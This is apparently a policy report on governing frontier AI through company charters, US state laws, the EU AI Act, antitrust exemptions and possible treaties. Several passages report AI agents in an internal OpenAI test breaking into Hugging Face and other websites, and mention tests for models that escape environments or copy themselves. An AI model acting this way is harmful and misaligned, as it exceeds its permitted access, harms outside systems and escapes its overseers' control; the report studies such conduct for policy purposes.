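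The note considers two remedies. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals. But somebody would have to measure safety, and such awards usually pay out after three years, before some dangers would appear. A company could also borrow money to pay staff in cash, using cheap debt that turns into shares if it abandons its mission. Existing shareholders who pushed for that change would lose part of their stake. But few investors want such debt, probably too few to finance a frontier AI company. The note concludes that people who think AI is a serious threat shouldn't leave the problem to private arrangements.

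Founders and employees can also push a company towards caution. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. A group of OpenAI employees left over concerns about the company's direction and founded Anthropic. They have since delayed a model while each held shares worth billions, which would be unexpected if the drift argument were right.

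Still, this kind of pressure lasts only while the people who apply it remain. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, in response to the protests, and dropped the promise in 2025. Fried thinks OpenAI became less safe after the 2023 crisis because cautious directors and researchers left. He told Fortune that anyone designing a company's governance should imagine successors "who are not as congenial". A charter written by cautious founders is therefore useful mainly if it also restrains their successors.

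### Most developers have no such commitment

A charter binds only its own company, and few frontier developers have put anything about safety in theirs. In the table, "none known" means no public account describes a safety limit or a mission guardian in the company's governing documents.

| Developer | Safety clause or mission guardian | Who has most control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors; no known limit on particular models | The seven co-founders, outside the trust's board seats |
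| OpenAI | A foundation appoints the directors, and its committee can halt a release | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Google | None known | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half the votes in its parent, Alphabet |
| Meta | None known | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of the votes |
| xAI | None known since it dropped its benefit status | Elon Musk, through SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | None known | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng |
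| Alibaba | None known | A partnership of senior managers, which can nominate most directors |

Google and Meta rely on safety policies rather than charter commitments. Gioino reports that the newer AI companies Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI haven't adopted a guardian structure like Anthropic's either. Zuckerberg has enough votes to add a safety clause to Meta's charter, but he could also delete it unless he gave someone else a veto.

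Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two companies do much for society, because rivals will take whatever profitable opportunities those companies give up. This is a good argument about the overall pace of AI, which one company can hardly change, but it is weaker for accidents. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, and a strict limit on OpenAI's internal tests might have prevented the attack regardless of what Google or DeepSeek did. A charter can reduce the danger from the company it binds, but a statute is needed to bind companies that would never volunteer.

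### Warning signs

A charter commitment is less likely to last if:

- only the company or its investors can sue over a breach, and the guardians can't sue in their own name;
- the company can change who is eligible to serve as a guardian or director;
- the guardians depend on the company for money or staff;
- the company can avoid the limit by selling, licensing or spinning off part of its business;
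- the staff answer to a chief executive whom the guardians can neither appoint nor dismiss;
- guardians' seats stay empty for months;
- the key agreements are secret, or the company can drop its commitment without telling the public;
- the mission is so vague that both sides in a dispute can claim to be following it;
- investors make new money conditional on weaker controls;
- the guardians have never forced the company to give up anything it wanted.

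## Backing company commitments with statutes and regulators

A statute can bind developers such as Google, Meta and xAI, which have no known safety limits in their charters. Without writing the limits themselves, lawmakers can require each developer to publish a safety policy, and penalise any developer that breaks its policy or makes false statements about it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind for frontier AI.

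### How a promise becomes a duty

Suppose a company's safety policy says it will not release a model that could help build a biological weapon until the model's safeguards pass a test, and the company then releases such a model without testing them. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the release would break the law, and the state's attorney general could seek a civil penalty. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists failing to publish the policy and failing to report an incident as further violations. Falsely claiming that the safeguards had passed would also be a violation, unless the company had reasonable grounds for the claim and made it in good faith.

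But the company can still rewrite its promise. SB 53 requires it to publish and explain any material change within 30 days, but no official has to approve it. A company that wanted to release the untested model could weaken its policy first and stay within the law.

SB 53 also lists topics that a policy must cover, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk and the security of model weights, but does not set an acceptable level of risk. Because a company is less likely to violate a policy that promises little, its lawyers have a reason to keep the policy vague. A legislature could reduce both problems by writing a few minimum safeguards into the statute and requiring a 90-day wait before any weakened policy takes effect.

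### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York first used a definition based on compute, but an amendment replaced it with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois uses the same revenue figure. A well-funded start-up with no product could therefore train a very capable model and avoid most of the duties.

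| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027; safety policies and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | Not in SB 53 | None | Every year |
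| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final signature to 27 March 2026. The amendment cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The final law also leaves out the outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But New York will charge large developers for the cost of oversight, so its new office should have its own money and staff.

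Illinois is the only one of the three to require outside audits in its main frontier law, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that private citizens can't sue under the law.

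An annual audit will often examine models that the company has already replaced. It may also find that the company fully complies with a weak policy. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, says lawmakers first need to define what an audit should measure. He's right, and his point is also a reason not to leave the standard entirely to each company's own policy.

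### What California's law missed

The first big test of SB 53 came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state found that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A company's loss of control over a model generally counts as a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured, and the attack injured no one.

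Lawmakers had considered a broader bill, but according to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The amendments also let companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing their assessments. Both changes mattered within a year, because the attack began in an internal test. A better law would require reports of near misses, as aviation safety programmes do, so that regulators learn about failures before they kill someone.

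The same amendments confirm that SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. Lawmakers reduced it from $10 million, but some summaries of the law still give the higher figure.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed two more bills intended to strengthen safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

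Attorney General Rob Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI seeks the $2,500 penalties in California's older unfair competition law rather than the $1 million available under SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents of lost control but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that's true, the state learned of the undisclosed incidents because it had the power to demand answers.

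Other states have used general laws. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A state can use general laws against harms nobody foresaw, but a company can't tell in advance what those laws require of an AI test.

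### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties directly. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information about them to companies that build products on them, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

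A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Under the code, developers of systemic-risk models must write a safety policy, as SB 53 also requires. They must also state in advance what level of risk they would accept, and hold back a model that exceeds it. The developer still proposes the level, though the AI Office can challenge it.

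Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. That would seem to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they go to market. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the agents ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model, so a developer could argue about which model caused the breach. The EU should close that gap, since the most capable models stay inside the company for their first months.

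Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or up to €15 million if that turnover was below €500 million. Companies can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

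No fine under these powers had become public by early December. Four months is a short time for a competition-style investigation, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market may deter companies more than the fines do, because they would lose revenue every day the model was unavailable.

### Would the fines deter anyone?

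Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. Over 92 days, that is about $185 million a day or $128,000 a minute. The table shows how long the company took to earn the amount of each maximum penalty.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | About one second |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About eight minutes |
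| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, if annual turnover were $68 billion | $2.04 billion | 11 days |

If all four quarters were like the third, the assumption used in the last row, the largest EU fine would be about 2,000 times the largest penalty for one violation of SB 53.

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the expected fine exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. The expected fine is *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance of having to pay and *F* is the amount. Suppose an early release would bring in an extra 5% of quarterly revenue, or $850 million, and the company has an even chance of paying the maximum fine. The expected fine is $500,000 under SB 53 and $1.02 billion under the AI Act, so under the AI Act the company would lose money on average by releasing early.

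The EU's fine stops deterring this release if the chance of paying it falls below about 42% (850 ÷ 2,040). The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, which favours companies that grow fast. If last year's turnover was a third of the current level, the maximum would be about $680 million. That is less than the $850 million gain from breaking the rule, so the fine wouldn't deter the release even if the company were certain to pay it.

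Anthropic has good reasons to obey SB 53 anyway. A violation could frighten business customers, give other plaintiffs evidence and lead to a court order that costs far more than $1 million. A prosecutor could also find several violations in one release. But these risks are a stronger deterrent for companies that want a good reputation, and the law also has to cover companies that don't.

California's SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have set penalties more in proportion to the size of the business. It would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a training run that cost $1 billion, the maximum first penalty would have been $100 million. A percentage of turnover is easier to check than a model's compute cost, and it can also be applied to violations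 that don't concern a particular model.

### The order that took two models offline

Governments can act much faster than these laws do if they already have a suitable power. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched earlier that week. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone.

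Dasgupta (2026) explains in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* that the Commerce Department used its export-control rules, which governments normally apply to physical goods such as advanced chips. Anthropic believed the government was worried that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without any trick. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

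Anthropic had restored access by 1 July. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls without explaining them. The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* notes that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after they disagreed about military uses of Claude. Without written reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a response to a danger or an extension of that dispute.

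Anthropic could have asked the department to reconsider, but it would have been unlikely to win quickly in court. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. Judges can still hear constitutional claims, but they tend to defer to the government on national security. The order also came with no published test, so the company didn't know what it had to fix.

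The government considered a more regular system before the order. In May it was discussing whether to require official clearance before some releases, which one White House adviser compared to drug approval, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Clearance would give companies criteria in advance, but it would respond slowly to a danger that appears after release. Congress could also keep an emergency power, with conditions such as written reasons within three days, expiry of any order after two weeks unless a court extends it, and a stated test for lifting it. Confidential annexes could protect details that would help attackers.

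The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has also opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă după scandalul AI-urilor*, citing Reuters, calls it the first formal US enforcement investigation into the dangers of AI agents that act on their own. The FTC can demand documents quickly and follow clearer procedures than the Commerce Department used in June. But it generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so it usually seeks an order first, and penalties follow only if the company breaks that order. The FTC also has no published standard for how safely a company must test a model, so it would have to argue that a particular failure misled or unfairly harmed consumers.

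### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Companies may want to commit jointly because none wants to slow down alone, but American antitrust law makes joint commitments risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output. A court might see an agreement to delay new models as a limit on output, although it could decide to examine a narrow safety measure more fully before ruling.

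AI companies that agreed with one another to slow down would risk violating the Sherman Act, even if their aim was safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Act doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous. Executives can go to prison for serious violations, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

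The companies can still do a good deal within the law. Each can slow down on its own, and they can jointly ask Congress for a limit. They can usually share methods for testing for dangerous abilities if they don't discuss prices or product plans. They could also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned agreement, but a favourable answer wouldn't stop a customer or a state from suing.

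Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may already offer an antitrust exemption. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits over agreements that the government considers necessary for national defence. Officials used it during the Covid pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. The president would have to support using it for AI, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

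An exemption written for AI would need to say which agreements it covers, who approves them and when they end. The author drafted this one as an illustration:

> (1) Developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP may agree to delay or limit the training, internal use or release of new models, once the Attorney General has approved the agreement in writing. (2) The Attorney General may approve only an agreement that addresses a stated catastrophic risk, is open to every such developer on equal terms, and ends within one year. (3) A government official attends every meeting under the agreement. The Attorney General publishes the agreement and the reasons for approving it. (4) Actions that an approved agreement requires do not breach federal or state antitrust law. Agreements on prices, wages, hiring or customers remain illegal.

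The exemption has to cover state law because state attorneys general can bring their own antitrust cases. Even with equal access, an agreement could still harm competition. If the three leading companies agreed to stop at the level they had already reached, a fourth could join on equal terms and still never catch up. The Attorney General should therefore have to consider whether a limit would lock in the leaders' advantage. A similar agreement in Europe would need to satisfy EU competition law.

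Congress could avoid most of this by imposing the limit itself. If a statute required every developer to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, the companies would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement. An exemption is more useful as an interim measure, or for details that companies understand better than legislators do.

### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. The technology industry wants one national standard, and the White House wants to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states whose AI laws the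 administration considered "onerous".

The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while still letting them protect children and enforce general laws against fraud. That would endanger the state laws on frontier AI, but Bonta's lawsuit would be more likely to survive because it relies on general law.

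The executive order does not itself cancel any state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no power to do so (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An order can't replace a statute, but lawsuits and the threat of losing money can still influence states. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. In July the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's, and Butler's group disputes the FTC's authority too.

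Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes their June draft. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but it would also have subjected large developers to outside audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The maximum daily penalty for one violation is about half a per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue. The auditors would have had full access to company records, staff and systems, more than the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have now.

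Their formal bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting state laws stand if they protect people better than the federal law, an approach that Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls "floor preemption".

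The case for national rules is strongest for catastrophic risks. A model trained in Texas can help someone attack a hospital in Ohio, and most states don't have the staff to examine a frontier model. A company that obeys one clear law can spend less on lawyers and more on safety. CCIA estimates that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that depends on the group's assumption that AI would spread faster and raise tax revenue.

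The fear of 50 conflicting state laws is less convincing for frontier AI. New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, and the differences shown in the table are small for companies with billions in revenue. Schruers's better examples concern other subjects, such as online age checks, where one state may require a company to collect information that another forbids it to keep.

A stronger argument against pre-emption is that AI advances too quickly for states to wait. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, accepts that federal law should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the time horizon of AI models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double ten times in three years, growing about a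 thousandfold. A freeze would stop states from responding and leave the response to Congress, which has not yet passed a frontier AI law.

A federal floor seems the best option, because it would protect people in states without AI laws and let other states go further. The statute would have to define "more protective". A state might require audits less often than the federal law but make them more thorough, and companies would spend years in court over which rule applied. Congress could avoid this by setting a separate minimum for each requirement, such as how often audits take place and what auditors may see.

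Congress had not passed any such law by December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats after November's elections, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted her changes. The old bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January. If Trump vetoed a new one and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need some Republican votes. None of the panelists Keith quotes was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill requiring companies to publish safety policies and report incidents.

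## Choosing what an AI treaty should require

Even a strict American statute would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, which develop their models in China, and American developers often cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down. A treaty could put both countries under the same limit. Its drafters first have to decide how much it should require. The table lists the main options, roughly from least to most demanding.

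| Option | Main duty | Parties it needs | Nearest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Tell other states quickly about serious AI incidents | Two are enough to start | The US–China agreement on an incident channel (2026) |
| Shared tests | Test frontier models to a common standard before release | The developers' home states, or large markets that can refuse untested models | "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (2026) |
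| Framework convention | Report, meet regularly and negotiate binding protocols later | As many states as possible | The UN climate convention (1992) |
| Inspection agency | Admit international inspectors | The United States, China and other states with large data centres | The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute (1956) |
| Cap or halt | Forbid training above a compute threshold | The same states, plus those that make advanced chips | A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) |

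### Notifying other states of incidents

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed the idea in New York, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). The article compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both sides knew then what a nuclear incident was, but neither the US nor China has said which AI incidents would justify a call or what obligations it would have to the other.

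Such a call might become necessary if one country's AI agents hacked into another's computers. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. If American AI agents got into a Chinese power company's network in the same way, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the article, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other.

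Nuclear agreements offer some usable wording. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon. The convention that states concluded after Chernobyl applies when a release of radioactive material may cross a border and affect another country's safety. An AI clause could also start from the effect on another country. The author drafted this one as an illustration:

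> (1) A party shall notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system developed or run in its territory has, or may have, entered a computer system in the other's territory without permission. (2) The same duty applies if someone steals the weights of a frontier model, or if such a model operates outside its developer's control. (3) The notice states the time, the systems affected and the steps taken. A party may withhold details that would help an attacker. (4) A notice is not an admission of legal responsibility.

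The words "or may have" matter because a government that waited for proof could give notice weeks late. The last sentence is there because states would keep quiet if a notice exposed them to claims for damages. Espionage is a problem for the clause, since neither government will report its own spies' use of AI. The clause would have to exclude state operations, and when no notice came, each side would then wonder whether the other had missed an accident or was hiding an operation.

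A government can only pass on what it knows, so a treaty duty to share information would also need a domestic reporting duty that covers attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which California's law did not cover. A channel between two governments would not have helped Australia, so other countries would need a multilateral one.

### Sharing tests before release

Governments could start by exchanging testing methods. They could go further and agree on a minimum set of tests that each country runs on its own developers, or let foreign testers examine the models themselves. Each step reveals more, which creates risks. A good test of hacking ability can also serve as a guide to hacking, and a developer that has seen the test questions can train its model on them.

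Tests for loss of control would therefore be a sensible place to begin. China would gain little it could use as a weapon from learning how American evaluators check whether a model tries to escape a test environment or copy itself to another server. Each country would benefit if the other's models passed these tests.

China would have to change its laws less than the United States would. It already requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, although the assessment mostly concerns forbidden content. American pre-release reviews are voluntary under an executive order, according to an essay in the magazine Persuasion. Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese business publication Caixin in late November that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Any such duty should also cover internal tests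 and the use of a new model to develop a more capable one.

Other governments could impose tests without waiting for the United States or China. The European Commission can already restrict a dangerous model in the EU market, and a group of countries could refuse models that had not passed a common test. That would give developers a strong commercial reason to comply, but it would not cover a model that a company used only in its home country.

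### A framework convention with later protocols

A framework convention sets a general aim, establishes regular meetings and leaves the difficult limits to later agreements, called protocols. States can join the convention without joining every protocol. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September that governments should consider "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", The Irish Times reports. His model was the UN's approach to climate change.

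The history of climate treaties should worry anyone who wants binding limits on AI soon. The United States ratified the 1992 climate convention but never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which contained the first binding cuts in emissions. The ozone agreements did better. States adopted a framework convention in 1985 and a protocol with limits two years later, after scientists had found the ozone hole and while manufacturers were developing substitutes for the chemicals that caused it.

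The ozone protocol also lets its members vote to tighten the limit on a chemical it already covers. If two-thirds agree and some further conditions are met, the new limit binds all members, including those who voted against it. This procedure is worth copying, because an AI protocol could use it to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve. Without it, every change would need a new round of ratifications, and the threshold would be out of date long before the last state had ratified.

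A government that wants to delay could use a framework convention to appear to be acting. The convention could make this harder by including one modest duty that applies from the start, such as incident notification, and a date by which members must vote on a first protocol.

### What the Council of Europe's convention leaves out

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the closest thing to a general AI treaty, and its members had little difficulty agreeing on its aims. It sets a general duty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lists principles such as transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system seriously affects must have a way to complain. Under Article 16, governments must ensure that AI risks are identified, assessed and reduced, and where appropriate must require tests before first use. They must also consider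 whether to ban or suspend uses that they find incompatible with human rights.

The convention's exemptions leave out much of what matters for frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. For companies that don't act on behalf of a public authority, each party can choose between the convention's obligations and other suitable measures. Article 3 also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

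A lawyer could argue that the attack on Hugging Face fell within the exception for harmful testing, because agents that break into a company's servers may expose people's private data. But a developer that trained a far more dangerous model without incident would not be covered by the convention until it made the model available. The convention contains no compute threshold and no duty to protect model weights or warn other governments. It was drafted to protect people from bad uses of AI, such as a biased system for awarding welfare benefits, and it suits that purpose reasonably well.

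In late October the EU was still the only party to have ratified the convention. The members could add a protocol on frontier models, but they would have to negotiate it without China, which has not signed, and with an American government that shows no interest in ratifying the convention.

### An agency with inspectors

People who want an international AI agency usually compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes inspections compulsory for countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors voluntarily, to civilian sites they choose. An AI agency with the IAEA's powers would therefore be weakest in the two countries that lead in frontier AI, which have the most to inspect.

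An AI agency could begin with less intrusive work, such as setting standards for tests, and get inspection powers through a later protocol. It would at least have trained staff when governments decided they wanted inspections. But its founders should acknowledge that setting standards alone would not make it an atomic energy agency for AI.

### The proposal to halt

The most detailed text for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would stop developing more dangerous models until they could do so safely, while people would keep access to today's safe applications.

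The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It allows runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if the developer declares them and accepts monitoring. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of an existing model, because companies could otherwise keep improving the large models they already have. These limits are very low. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties and a hundredth of California's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

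Members would also have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it where inspectors can monitor it. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who hid a cluster just below the limit could therefore train a small model but would take years to break the main ban. A new technical body would track chips, oversee permitted training and propose changes to the thresholds.

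MIRI also wants to stop research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This is the most controversial part of the draft, but the cap would not stay effective without it. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the compute needed halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it would fall to the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 6.6 halvings, or four and a half years, and sooner if AI speeds up the research.

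Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect a new idea. A discovery that makes chatbots cheaper to run may also make it easier to train a superintelligence, so a ban on such research would cover much of ordinary computer science. American courts would also ask whether the ban violated the right to free speech. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

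MIRI admits that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement, and that progress in AI could make it less effective. In November 2025, it believed the terms were technically sufficient. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves what would have taken almost three times as much then, so the thresholds may already need to be lowered.

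### A treaty that waits for a warning

A conditional treaty requires much less at the start. Its members agree now on what they will stop and what evidence will require them to stop, and development continues until that evidence appears. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a version in which models above a compute threshold need strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of their developers' security and management, and could order a pause if the risk were unacceptable.

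This approach is attractive because people who disagree about the danger can sign the same text. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy should expect the pause never to take effect, so it has little reason to refuse. MIRI's draft, by contrast, requires governments to accept the argument for extreme danger before they sign.

Choosing the trigger would be difficult, though. If a treaty had made autonomous hacking of a well-defended company its trigger, the Hugging Face attack would arguably have met that condition in July, yet governments showed little interest in a general halt afterwards. A government whose companies are ahead will always have a motive to say that a test was flawed or that the model only looked dangerous, so the treaty's members should not vote on whether the condition has been met. They could name the tests in advance and let a majority of a small group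 of institutes decide, with a pause as the default if the institutes miss their deadline.

A pause would also need chip records and trained inspectors from its first day. If members took six months after the warning to organise these, and the time horizon of AI models kept doubling every 3.6 months, that horizon would more than triple before they were ready. The best design would probably combine the two proposals. Members would register large clusters now, as MIRI suggests, and the cap would take effect only after the warning. Companies could keep training until then, but governments would have to accept some monitoring before they were convinced they needed it.

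### The declarations of 2026

None of the year's multilateral texts contains a binding limit. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that focused on access to AI, economic growth and voluntary cooperation. According to Kommersant, Stanford's AI100 project concluded in November that summit declarations have had no legal force and no effect on norms, and that discussion had moved from safety to economic benefits.

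The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly forum for governments and others, with its first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither can restrict a developer, but the panel has become more outspoken. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that in September the panel described existing safeguards as "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack.

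Norway and Finland launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on the same day. According to The Tribune, the leaders of 20 countries and the EU, 22 people in all, initially signed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. They want mandatory safety tests by independent evaluators and international reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not sign. The call is not binding, but it sets out the parts of a treaty more clearly than the Delhi declaration did.

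The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue of the year in September, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed to hold another exchange by November. Ten days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the dialogue still had no public rules for a channel to report serious incidents. Bessent then said the dialogue would cover testing methods and a direct way to raise the alarm about such incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

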